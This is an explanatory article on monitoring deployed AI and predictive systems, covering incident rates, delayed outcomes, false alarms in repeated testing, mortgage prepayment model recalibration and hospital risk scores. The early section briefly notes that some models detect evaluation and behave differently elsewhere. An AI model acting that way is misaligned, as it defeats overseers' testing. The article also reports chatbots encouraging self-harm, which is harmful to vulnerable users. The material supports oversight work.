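# Monitoring deployed AI systems against observed incidents and outcomes

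## What outcome monitoring measures and why repeated checks mislead

Outcome monitoring means checking a released AI system against what happens when people use it. A developer, a deploying organisation or a regulator collects records of use, compares them with its expectations from earlier testing, and revises those expectations, the system or the permitted use when the two disagree. An outcome is what happened in a case the system acted on, such as a patient's readmission, a loan repaid early or a crash. Similar practices existed earlier in aviation safety, drug surveillance and software engineering. By about 2008, software teams were adopting automated checks throughout a program's life, and operators of machine-learning models later adapted them. Those checks cover only part of what a modern AI system needs.

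Most large developers also test their systems before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, explains why those tests cannot settle how a system will behave in use. Testers choose the inputs and work in a controlled setting, but real users bring requests and circumstances that nobody anticipated. Most current systems can also give different answers to the same request, so passing a test does not guarantee that the next answer will be acceptable. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated and may behave differently elsewhere. A test of a few thousand cases will also usually miss a failure that occurs once in a million uses.

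### The monitoring cycle

Pre-release tests can supply an expected rate of harmful events. Monitoring starts there and runs in a cycle: state an expected rate, observe, test, update, act. For example, a hypothetical pharmacy chain releases an assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. Testers ran 50,000 simulated conversations and found 10 in which the advice would have led a customer to take a harmful dose, so the chain expects 2 harmful events per 10,000 conversations. In the first month, customers hold 50,000 conversations, and staff find 19 harmful events instead of the expected 10.

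If the true rate were exactly 2 per 10,000, a month with 19 or more events would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. This figure overstates the evidence of trouble, because the expected rate is itself an estimate based on only ten events. A test that treats both counts as uncertain gives about a 7% chance that at least 19 of the 29 events would fall in the month of real use if the true rates were equal. With equal weight on both samples, the chain's new estimate is 29 events in 100,000 conversations, or 2.9 per 10,000. The estimate should be higher if the chain trusts real conversations more than simulated ones, as it probably should. The chain acts when the estimate passes a threshold chosen beforehand. For instance, it might stop the system from answering questions about children's doses once the estimate passes 3 per 10,000. After such a change, the chain starts the cycle again, because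 the old expected rate described a different system.

Practitioners often lack performance baselines. Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had established them, and Rao and colleagues list baselines and the thresholds that should trigger a correction among the gaps in current practice.

### What an incident count contains

Many overseers have no complete log of harm, so they work from incidents. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that government monitoring in other domains yields reports of near misses, malfunctions and medical complications.

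Three quantities determine how many incidents appear in a record. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, counted in miles, patients, conversations or agent runs. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. The reporting rate is the share of harmful events that reach the record. Multiplied together they give the count:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

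*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on the same decomposition, because a raw count mixes all three components. A made-up example covering two years at the pharmacy chain, where customers and staff report only some of the harm, shows how far a count can mislead.

| | Year one | Year two | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
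| Exposure (conversations) | 600,000 | 1,500,000 | 2.5 |
| Harm rate | 2 per 10,000 | 1 per 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Harmful events | 120 | 150 | 1.25 |
| Reporting rate | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Recorded incidents | 30 | 60 | 2.0 |

The count doubles even though harm per conversation halves. Total harm still grows by a quarter because use rises 2.5-fold, so the falling rate is no reason to worry less about the people harmed. Adjusting for use helps, but it isn't enough when the reporting rate also changes. An analyst who divides the doubled count by the 2.5-fold rise in use, and assumes a constant reporting rate, would conclude that the harm rate fell by 20% when it fell by 50%. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute figures because stable biases cancel between periods. The argument is sound when biases are stable, but press attention can change the reporting rate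 from one year to the next.

The choice of exposure matters too. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, and they have the analyst fix the subject, the opportunity, the harmful event and the period before counting anything. For the pharmacy, the analyst might count how many of each month's conversations in which a customer asks for a dose lead to a harmful dose. A rate across all conversations would rise whenever a larger share of them were about doses, even if the assistant answered every kind of question as well as before.

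Real figures of this sort are scarce. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position* (2024), urged governments to join data on how people use AI models with data on incidents and impacts, which would supply the missing denominators. Mengesha and colleagues had to build theirs from proxies when they studied conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that between 2024 and 2025 such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm per exposure therefore fell to about 55% of its earlier level.

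That fall deserves caution because the improvement was an input to the calculation, and no independent count of outcomes confirms it. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the harm figure by multiplying their exposure estimate by a share of undesired responses. They derived that share from OpenAI's published results for its own models and applied it to every other company's chatbots.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

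Even a perfect record of outcomes can be out of date. A bank learns which card payments were fraudulent days or weeks later, when customers complain, and a hospital may wait months or years to learn whether a prediction came true. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this interval the blind period. Even a very sensitive test of outcomes cannot raise an alarm until the outcomes are known.

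During the blind period, overseers often watch the inputs for drift, which is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. If the pharmacy's customers start asking more about children's medicines, overseers can see it in the conversations. A change in how often the outcome occurs is only partly visible from the inputs. If fraudsters adopt a new method but keep their payments looking like ordinary purchases, the inputs stay the same and only their relation to fraud changes. Solozobov injected artificial drift into a set of about 590,000 transactions and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of proxy measures detected the drift whenever the inputs had changed, but missed it when only the relation had changed. These misses were certain in advance because the experiment held the inputs fixed in those cases, and it doesn't estimate how often real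 fraud takes that form.

Another stopgap relies on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated system scores a group of payments at 10%, about one in ten will prove fraudulent, and an overseer can compute the system's expected accuracy from its scores alone. But if the true share in that group rises to 20% while the scores stay at 10%, the computed accuracy does not change. Solozobov points out that such estimates are typically too favourable under this kind of drift, which is when the overseer most needs them.

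Other outcomes are never observed. A bank that blocks a payment cannot observe whether it would have turned out to be fraudulent, and there is often no reference answer for checking a chatbot's open-ended response. Incident records are also delayed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) observes that databases typically file AI incidents by the date of the report, which can be days to months after the event. If half of a month's incidents are reported only after the month ends, the count at the end of that month will include only half of them. Analysts can correct for this by estimating the usual distribution of delays and scaling up recent counts to match, as long as the pattern of delays stays the same.

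### Repeated checks and false alarms

Suppose outcomes arrive on time and the team tests them every month at the conventional 5% level. Each test then has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which is a signal of deterioration when nothing has deteriorated. If the monthly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm passes one half in the fourteenth month and reaches about 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴) after two years. If the team instead re-tests one growing body of data, the chance rises more slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but at a fixed 5% threshold it still approaches certainty as testing continues indefinitely.

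The preprint *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect in a setup now common among companies with language-model products. One model, the judge, scores another model's answers, and engineers watch for a drop in the scores. To find out whether the judge itself had changed, Li compared its scores with human labels on a fixed set of items and re-ran a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window each time a new score arrived. This procedure raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Where the judge did change, 16 of 60 apparent detections came before the change. A monitor that raises alarms this often can have a high detection rate simply because some of its alarms happen to follow a real change.

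A threshold that ignores sample size adds to the false alarms. Many banks monitor their inputs with the population stability index, which sorts a variable into bins, takes the current share *p* and the reference share *q* in each bin, and sums (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*). By convention, a value above 0.2 counts as a significant shift. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran the index for 30 simulated days on data that had not drifted. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 with 100 records, and on fewer than two with 200. The main reason is that small samples inflate the index. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average value of about 9/50, or 0.18, just under the threshold.

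The standard remedy is to divide the permitted error rate among the tests. To hold the chance of any false alarm over 24 months at 5%, each monthly test must have a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. Singh applied such a correction across the columns of the data, but not across days, and concluded that it cut false alarms substantially. However, the paper's detailed tables show identical counts with and without the correction, so its finding about small batches is safer to use.

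A stricter threshold also lengthens the detection delay, which is the time or exposure between a real change and the alarm. We now assume that the pharmacy chain knows its expected rate, 10 harmful events a month, and records every event.

| Alarm when a month has | Chance of a false alarm in 24 months | Average wait if the harm rate rises by half | Average wait if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more events | 70% | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |
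| 21 or more events | 4% | 12 months | 2.3 months |

The stricter rule almost eliminates false alarms, but it takes a year on average to detect a 50% rise in events, and customers are exposed to the worse assistant in the meantime. More data would shorten the delay. With ten times as many conversations, the chain would expect 100 events a month, and an equally strict rule would detect the same 50% rise in its first month more than nine times in ten. Rare harms produce too few events for this, so whoever sets the rule has to judge whether a false alarm or a delay does more harm.

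A team therefore cannot judge a detector by its false-alarm rate without also measuring how often it catches real changes. Li tuned a classical detector to stay within its false-alarm limit, and it caught one real change in the judge only 8% of the time. One of Singh's detectors almost never raised a false alarm, but it also almost never found drift. Teams that check often can use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that can be checked at any time without increasing the false-alarm probability. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026), monitors built for such continuous checking stayed below their false-alarm limit in every case tested, but they still need time to gather evidence after a real change.

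### The state of practice

Practitioners have not yet settled how often to check deployed AI systems. One participant in the workshops behind NIST AI 800-4 asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, held three of these workshops in April and May 2025 for federal staff, outside specialists and members of NIST's AI Consortium. The report puts total attendance above 250, though its attendance figures add up to 216. The center's staff also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring, and the team applied the same categories to passages from the papers.

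| Category | What the overseer measures |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure delivers consistent service |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and guidelines |
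| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects on people |

The report lists drift and missing outcome data as barriers to functionality monitoring. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues say this may mean researchers have neglected the subject.

Their central finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all "nascent". The report collects difficulties described by practitioners and published papers, but it tests no monitoring method and covers incident monitoring only briefly. A year after the workshops, Mengesha and colleagues also found no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data over time. They noted that the European Union's AI Act requires some providers to monitor their systems but doesn't specify a method of analysis. Rao and colleagues cite work that finds no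 clear definition of "AI incident" and different inclusion criteria in each incident database. Two databases can therefore record different totals for the same month even if every event was reported to both.

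## Mortgage prepayment models and the choice between recalibrating and rebuilding

Monitoring teams can check a mortgage prepayment model against more outcomes, and sooner, than they can most predictive systems. A borrower prepays by paying off a mortgage early, usually by refinancing at a lower rate or selling the house. The lender loses the interest it expected to earn, so lenders and investors try to predict which borrowers will prepay and when. With 20,000 loans and a prepayment rate of 1.5% a month, a monitoring team sees about 300 prepayments a month. The prediction also has little effect on the borrower's decision, whereas a hospital's risk score can change a patient's treatment and therefore the outcome.

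If interest rates fall and more borrowers refinance than a prepayment model predicted, the team can either recalibrate the model or rebuild it. Recalibrating means adjusting the predicted probabilities to match recent outcomes. Rebuilding the model on new data takes longer and can introduce new errors. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, lists adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as possible responses to persistent errors. It gives no rule for choosing among them and sets no enforceable standard. The guidance covers prepayment models but excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a bank's chatbot.

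### Intercept and slope

A prepayment model gives each loan a probability *p* of prepaying in the coming month. Statisticians usually convert this to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), or logit(*p*) for short, because adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies every loan's odds by the same factor. Let θ be the log-odds that the model predicted for a loan, and let Y = 1 mean that the loan prepaid. The team can then fit a correction with two parameters to the outcomes:

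logit P(Y = 1) = α + βθ

Here α is the calibration intercept and β is the calibration slope. The targets are 0 for the intercept and 1 for the slope (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). With the slope at 1, a positive intercept means the model underestimates every loan's odds of prepayment by the same factor. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Relative to the rest, the loans rated least likely to prepay do so more often than predicted, and those rated most likely do so less often.

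Suppose the model predicted that 1.5% of loans would prepay in a month and 2.2% did, in a portfolio whose loans all have similar scores. The log-odds of 1.5% are −4.18 and those of 2.2% are −3.79, so α has risen by about 0.39. Adding 0.39 to a loan's log-odds multiplies its odds by about 1.48. A loan with a predicted probability of 5% has odds of 0.0526, which become 0.0777, or a probability of about 7.2%. The team makes the same addition for every loan. The ranking of the loans stays the same, and nobody has to retrain anything. (A portfolio with a wide range of scores needs a slightly larger shift, which the team finds by fitting α to all the loans at once.)

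Adjusting the intercept α cannot correct a changed slope. If the model predicts a 5% probability of prepayment for one loan and 1% for another, the first loan's predicted odds are 5.2 times the second's. With a slope of 0.65, the true ratio is only 2.9. Changing α multiplies both loans' odds by the same factor and leaves the ratio at 5.2, so the team has to find out why the scores distinguish the loans less well than the predictions imply.

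That review may still find that recalibrating is enough. If the calibration slope is 0.65, multiplying every predicted log-odds by 0.65 would bring the slope back to 1 without changing how the model ranks loans by risk. Doubling every log-odds would likewise halve the slope and leave the ranking unchanged. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, reviewed 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. That reading is easy to make but wrong, because a model can have a slope of exactly 1 while all its predictions are far too low, an error that shows up in the intercept instead.

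Rebuilding also needs far more data than recalibrating. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared the options on records of US lung transplants from 2010 to 2015, with about 60 deaths among each quarter's patients. One version of the mortality model never changed, another had its intercept reset every quarter, and another had all 15 parameters refitted every quarter. They scored each version on the next quarter's patients, using measures that included the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

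| Quarterly strategy | Parameters estimated | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Reset the intercept | 1 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Refit the whole model | 15 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Refitting the model on one quarter's deaths left almost no relation between predicted and actual risk. When each refit used two years of data, overall prediction error fell to the level of the recalibrated versions, but never below it. The transplant model was weak to begin with, so these exact figures will not carry over to mortgages. Still, the result fits Van Calster and colleagues' suggestion to adjust the intercept first and refit the whole model only with a relatively large sample.

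### Evidence that accumulates from month to month

Before choosing a repair, the team has to establish that something has changed. Because it checks every month, it can use an e-process. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains an e-process as the capital of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis, starting with $1 and staking everything each round. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse and the gambler cannot expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

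For a single rate, the gambler can bet with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under an alternative divided by their probability under the hypothesis. Let the hypothesis be that 1.5% of loans prepay each month and the alternative that 2% do. Each loan that prepays multiplies the gambler's capital by 0.02/0.015, or 1.33. Each loan that does not prepay multiplies it by 0.98/0.985, or 0.995. In a month with 1,000 loans and 22 prepayments, the capital grows by a factor of

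(0.02/0.015)²² × (0.98/0.985)⁹⁷⁸ ≈ 3.9

Over three such months in a row, it rises from 1 to 3.9, then to 15, then to 58. A team that raises an alarm at 20 would do so in the third month.

The threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. Under the hypothesis, each loan multiplies the gambler's capital on average by 0.015 × 1.33 + 0.985 × 0.995, which is 1 apart from rounding. No rule for quitting can make a fair game profitable, so the gambler's average capital on quitting is at most the starting $1. If the gambler quits on reaching $20 and has probability *q* of ever getting there, that average is at least $20*q*, so *q* can't exceed 1/20. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, warn that this protection may reduce the ability to detect real changes.

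How well the bet works depends partly on the alternative the gambler chooses. If that guess is correct, the likelihood ratio is the best possible bet in the sense defined in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), which is that no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm. A bad guess can hide a real change. In the example, the capital grows only in months with at least 18 prepayments. If the true rate has risen from 1.5% to 1.7%, a typical month has 17, and the capital shrinks by about a tenth in each such month even though the hypothesis is false. Chugg and colleagues stress that a small value need not support the hypothesis, since the gambler may have bet badly or timidly.

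Detecting a late change takes longer because the gambler has lost money by then. After a year in which exactly 15 loans in 1,000 prepay each month, the gambler's dollar has shrunk to about $0.0002. If the count then jumps to 22, the gambler must first recover those losses, so the alarm comes in the ninth month after the jump instead of the third. A common remedy is to open a new $1 bet every month and add up the capital of all the bets. The sum reacts faster to late changes but gives a weaker guarantee against false alarms. With a threshold of $20, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months, whereas a single bet has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one.

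An alarm shows only that the old rate is wrong, while a confidence sequence also estimates the new one. To build it, the team runs a separate e-process against every candidate rate and, each month, keeps the candidates whose e-process has not reached 20. If the rate is constant, the chance that the remaining range ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%.

A gambler who doesn't know which alternative to choose can spread the stake evenly over all rates from 0.5% to 5%. With 22 prepayments per 1,000 loans every month, the rates not yet ruled out run from about 1.5% to 3.1% after three months and from 1.8% to 2.7% after a year. A conventional 95% interval from the same year of data would be narrower, from 1.9% to 2.5%, but it would be valid only if the team looked at the data once. The old rate of 1.5% is ruled out in the fourth month, one month later than with the well-chosen bet on 2%. The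 range is more useful to a lender than the alarm, because a rise to 1.8% calls for a different correction than a rise to 2.7%.

Researchers have built more general monitors on the same principle. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's average error exceeds a limit, with almost no assumptions about how the data change. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tests for any loss of calibration in a model's probabilities and estimates when the change began, which can be well before the alarm. Both methods control false alarms. But either a shifted intercept or a changed slope can trigger them, so the team cannot tell from the alarm alone how to respond. Timans and colleagues leave how to update the model to later work.

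### A test on 1.3 million loans

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, designed monitors that separate the two kinds of change and ran them on past mortgages from Freddie Mac, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders and publishes data on how they perform. According to Freddie Mac's *Single-Family Loan-Level Dataset General User Guide* (2026), the public sample contains 50,000 randomly chosen loans for each full year of origination. Xu used the 26 years from 1999 to 2024, a total of 1.3 million loans and 69.3 million monthly records. The standard dataset covers only fixed-rate mortgages, and Freddie Mac does not guarantee that it is complete or error-free.

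The main model combines many decision trees. Xu retrained one version every January on the previous ten years of data to represent a lender that rebuilds its model on a schedule. Other versions were not updated after 2003, 2006, 2009, 2012 or 2015. A simpler regression model served as a comparison. The monitors covered 20,000 loans a month. Xu set the baseline on data from 2001 to 2003, developed the analysis on data from 2004 to 2015, and held back data from January 2016 to August 2025 for a later check.

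The baseline slope was 0.759 rather than 1, so the scores were too extreme from the start. Xu therefore compared the model with its own past performance and set the lowest acceptable slope at 0.646, which is 0.10 below the lower end of the baseline's 95% interval (0.746). For the two loans in the earlier example, with predicted probabilities of 5% and 1%, the odds would differ by a factor of 3.5 at the baseline slope and 2.9 at the lowest acceptable slope.

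Refitting the slope β each month while holding the intercept at its old value confuses changes in one parameter with changes in the other. Most loans have log-odds of around −4, where raising the intercept has nearly the same effect as lowering the slope. In the earlier example, where prepayments rose from 1.5% to 2.2%, a slope of 0.91 with no change in the intercept would fit the new average as well as a higher intercept would. When Xu tried this method on the retrained model, the fitted slope had a correlation of −0.96 with the intercept. The correlation was the same in simulated data whose true slope never changed.

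Xu's solution is to take the number of prepayments each month as given and to look only at which loans prepaid. Suppose that exactly one of the two example loans prepays. At a slope of 1, the chance that it is the one with the higher score is 5.2/(5.2 + 1), or 84%. At a slope of 0.646, it is 74%. The intercept plays no part, because a refinancing wave multiplies both loans' odds by the same factor and the factor cancels. For a whole month the formula is

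P(these loans prepay, given their number) = exp(β*T*) / *Z*(β)

where *T* is the sum of the predicted log-odds of the loans that prepaid, and *Z*(β) adds up the same exponential over every possible set of that many loans. Each month then supplies a likelihood ratio for one slope against another, and the product over months is an e-process. The team never has to estimate the intercept, even if it changes every month.

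### How much a falling AUC reveals

Many teams monitor the AUC instead, which is the chance that a loan that prepaid had a higher score than one that did not. Xu tested how much the AUC would vary if the slope stayed constant. For each month, Xu kept the actual loans and number of prepayments, redrew at random which loans prepaid under a slope of 0.759, and recomputed the AUC. For the retrained model, the variance of these simulated AUCs was 78% of the observed variance in 2004–2015 (95% interval 57% to 100%) and 70% in the held-back period (48% to 100%).

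By this estimate, changes in the mix of loans and the number of prepayments, together with chance, can account for most of the AUC's movement. A team that rebuilt its model whenever the AUC dropped would often be reacting to these factors. However, the intervals are wide, and the share of movement explained depends on the slope that Xu held constant. It ranged from 67% to 90% across three choices of slope and both periods. The method failed for the model frozen in 2015, where the simulated variance was 2.7 times the observed variance, so the percentage of variation "reproduced" isn't meaningful.

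These figures also did not come from the planned test. Before downloading the loan records, Xu registered a prediction that a formula for the expected AUC, given each month's loans, would explain at least 70% of the variation in the actual AUC. It explained between 7% and 45%. Both results can hold, because a simulation can match the size of random swings that no formula can predict month by month. Together they support only the weaker claim that the AUC moves about as much as it would be expected to with a constant slope. Nobody has shown what caused any particular drop.

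### The alarms of 2018 and 2019

Xu used the held-back years to run three monitors on both the retrained model and the model frozen in 2015. The level monitor checks whether the odds differ from the model's predictions by more than about 10%. The slope-floor test is a single bet, opened in January 2016, that the slope has fallen below 0.646. The slope-change rule starts a new confidence sequence for the slope every month and raises an alarm when no slope value lies inside all of them.

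| Monitor | Retrained model | Model frozen in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Level monitor | January 2018 | January 2018 |
| Slope-floor test | No alarm | No alarm |
| Slope-change rule | August 2019, upward | April 2018, downward |

After its first alarm in January 2018, the level monitor was often above the threshold, as one would expect in a business that follows interest rates. It was above the threshold for 69 of the period's 116 months on the retrained model and 70 on the frozen one. Yearly retraining did not keep the level right, presumably because refinancing can change within a year and the model learns from ten years of data at a time. A lender in this position would need to recalibrate often, even if it rebuilt the model.

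The slope monitors disagreed because one tests whether the slope is too low and the other tests whether it has changed. The frozen model's slope over the whole period was about 0.76, with a range from 0.74 to 0.78, so it could fall and still stay well above the floor of 0.646. The slope-change rule has no floor and responds to any detectable change in either direction, even one too small to matter to the lender. The alarm on the retrained model was for an upward change, which could never have triggered a test for a slope that is too low.

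The slope-floor test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The slope-change rule is guaranteed only to run for an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm, which is a weak guarantee over a period of nearly ten years. It did much better when Xu simulated outcomes for the same loans with a constant slope of 0.759, raising a false alarm in about 4% of runs for the retrained model and under 2% for the frozen one. If the simulation's assumptions hold, the downward alarm of April 2018 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

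The alarm of August 2019 is less credible, and one unusual month probably set it off. The rule signalled a rise because the lowest slope compatible with August 2019 alone was 0.932, while the highest compatible with the whole stretch since April 2017 was 0.916. Looking back over the full period, however, Xu found that the average fitted slope fell from 0.954 before the alarm to 0.927 from that month on.

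Retraining can also cause alarms. In the earlier period, the rule signalled an upward change for the retrained model in January 2005, the month of its first retraining under the monitor. Retraining can stretch or compress the scores without making the ranking better or worse, which changes the slope. When Xu doubled the log-odds as a test, the rule raised an alarm that same month. A lender that rebuilds every year would have to set a new baseline for the slope each time, or it would keep investigating alarms caused by its own updates.

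Under Xu's proposed procedure, a lender recalibrates a model when its level is outside tolerance and reviews it only when its slope is below the floor. Neither model would have gone to review between 2016 and 2025, even though one had not been retrained since 2015. This is some evidence that lenders can postpone rebuilding for longer than the usual dashboards suggest. The case for postponing is weaker within particular groups of loans. For the model frozen in 2003, the fitted slope was 0.73 on the newest loans and 1.20 on the oldest. A single correction multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so it cannot bring both to 1. The lender would have to correct each group separately or rebuild.

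### What the mortgage result depends on

The 5% limit holds only if the statistical model behind it is right. Xu assumes that, given the month's intercept, each loan prepays independently of the others. The intercept absorbs a shock that multiplies every loan's odds of prepaying equally, such as a national fall in interest rates. But a shock to one group can cause false alarms. If a refinancing company advertises in one city, for example, loans there will prepay together, and the monitor may mistakenly detect a change in slope. When Xu simulated moderate group shocks, the false-alarm rate of one slope monitor stayed between 3.6% and 6.4%. That is reassuring for shocks of that size, but the simulation did not include the slope-change rule that produced the 2018 and 2019 alarms.

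The formula also assumes that one slope applies at every level of risk. For the retrained model, tests at the 5% level rejected this assumption in 16 of 144 months in the earlier period and 19 of 116 in the later one. Chance alone would produce about seven and six rejections, respectively. The departures were small, but they can affect whether the slope-floor test raises an alarm. In 2004–2015, the test raised an alarm on only one of six model versions, the simpler regression, in May 2007. That alarm disappeared when Xu allowed the relation between scores and outcomes to curve.

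Distinguishing a change in slope from a change in level also takes time. In one simulation with 4,000 loans a month, the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, well below the floor. A slope monitor that restarts its bet every month detected the fall in 99% of runs, but with a median delay of 45 months. A conventional running-sum chart took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the level had risen, so a team that relied on it would often review a model that needed only a new intercept. Xu's prediction that the new method would take at most half as long as the best existing one was wrong.

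Larger portfolios shorten the wait. With 2,000 loans, it took a median of 26 months to establish that a slope of 0.90 was below 1, counting only the simulated runs that established it. It took 4 months with 20,000 loans and 2 months with 50,000. A small lender that rebuilds its model on schedule might do so several times before a slope monitor could show whether the first rebuild was necessary.

The choice of monitor is also somewhat suspect. The registered plan relied on the monthly restarted bet, with an alarm expected on the frozen model but not on the retrained one. That happened in the earlier period, but in the held-back years, which were the strictest test, neither model set off an alarm. Xu acknowledges making the slope-floor test the primary monitor only after seeing the results. Its mathematical guarantee holds regardless of when an analyst picks it, but the late choice weakens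 the case that it is the right test for this job, which needs checking on fresh data.

These results come from one author's preprint, which replayed old records. No lender used these models or acted on the alarms, so the study doesn't show whether recalibrating in January 2018 would have saved money or whether a review in April 2018 would have found a fault. Xu examined whether months with evidence of a lower slope also had larger errors on the loans most likely to prepay. Adding that evidence to the level error explained at most another 2% of the variation in those errors. Xu had also planned to measure errors in cash flow and in the average life of the loans, which a lender would weigh against the cost of a rebuild, but did not compute them.

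## Hospital risk scores and treatment that changes the outcome

A hospital's risk score, unlike a prepayment model, prompts clinicians to prevent the outcome it predicts, and if they act well on it, fewer patients suffer that outcome. Researchers use the term "performativity" for this effect, in which a prediction changes the outcome because people act on it.

### A correct score that looks wrong

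Suppose a hospital scores 5,000 patients a year on their risk of an unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. The score gives 1,000 patients a risk of 40% and the other 4,000 a risk of 10%, and these figures are accurate for patients who get no extra care. Clinicians schedule a follow-up appointment for everyone at 30% or above, which halves their risk. As a result, 200 of the 1,000 high-risk patients are readmitted instead of 400.

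A team that compares predictions with outcomes now finds a readmission rate of 20% where the score predicted 40%. The calibration slope, which should be 1, is 0.45, because the two groups' log-odds differ by 1.79 in the predictions but only 0.81 in the outcomes. A slope that low would have sent one of the mortgage models in the previous section to review. Here, the gap is the benefit of the follow-up, not a fault in the score.

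If the team recalibrates both intercept and slope on these outcomes every year, it removes the warning that prompted the treatment.

| Year | Score shown to the high-risk group | Follow-up scheduled | Readmissions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20%, after recalibration on year 1 | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40%, after recalibration on year 2 | Yes | 200 |

Every other year, 200 patients who could have stayed at home return to hospital. Adjusting only the intercept makes the total number of predicted readmissions match the total observed, but it lowers the low-risk patients' score from a correct 10% to about 7%.

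Retraining a model from scratch carries the same risk. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis model whose alerts lead to earlier treatment and better survival. A new version trained on those patients may learn to associate signs of high risk with good outcomes.

Performativity can also make a score look better than it is. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because an earlier score rated that patient as high-risk, which helps make the prediction come true. Some outcomes, such as whether a patient in intensive care is delirious, depend on a clinician's judgement, and seeing the score may change that judgement.

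### Control charts and the cumulative sum

Hospitals already monitor infections, deaths and other results with control charts, which plot a statistic over time with limits that mark its normal range. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that hospitals set up dedicated units to monitor and update their AI systems with the same tools. The charts separate ordinary variation from the variation that follows an unexpected change, such as a new treatment guideline. After an alarm, the unit investigates the cause before deciding whether to change the model.

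The simplest chart, named after Walter Shewhart, judges each point alone and works well for isolated large errors. A lasting but moderate change may never produce an extreme week. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses instead:

new total = max(0, old total + observed − expected − slack)

A hypothetical ward discharges 100 patients a week, and their predicted risks add up to 15 expected readmissions. The team wants to detect a rise to 19, so it sets the slack at half that rise, or 2, and raises an alarm when the total passes 12. In the made-up record below, the readmission rate rises in week 4.

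| Week | Observed | Observed − 15 − 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | 19 | +2 | 5 |
| 6 | 21 | +4 | 9 |
| 7 | 18 | +1 | 10 |
| 8 | 21 | +4 | 14: alarm |

No single week here stands out. A Shewhart chart with an alarm at 25 readmissions would take 12 weeks on average to detect a rise to 19. The CUSUM takes between six and seven weeks, and both rules raise a false alarm roughly once in three or four years. Because the CUSUM total cannot fall below zero, a long good period does not delay the alarm, unlike in the gambler example, where losses before the prepayment rate changed did delay it.

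Feng and colleagues illustrated the method on a simulated system that forecasts blood pressure and warns of dangerous drops. They charted the two inputs and the forecasting errors separately, one patient at a time. They changed the relation between the inputs and blood pressure at patient 30, and the alarm came at patient 35. The change was large, and real changes may take much longer to detect. They set the false-alarm rate at 5% for each of the three charts, so the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 15%.

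When outcomes take months to arrive, they suggest charting an earlier substitute. A team whose model predicts survival at 30 days could check how well it predicts survival at 5 days. A substitute too crude to prove that a drug works can still be good enough here, since a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

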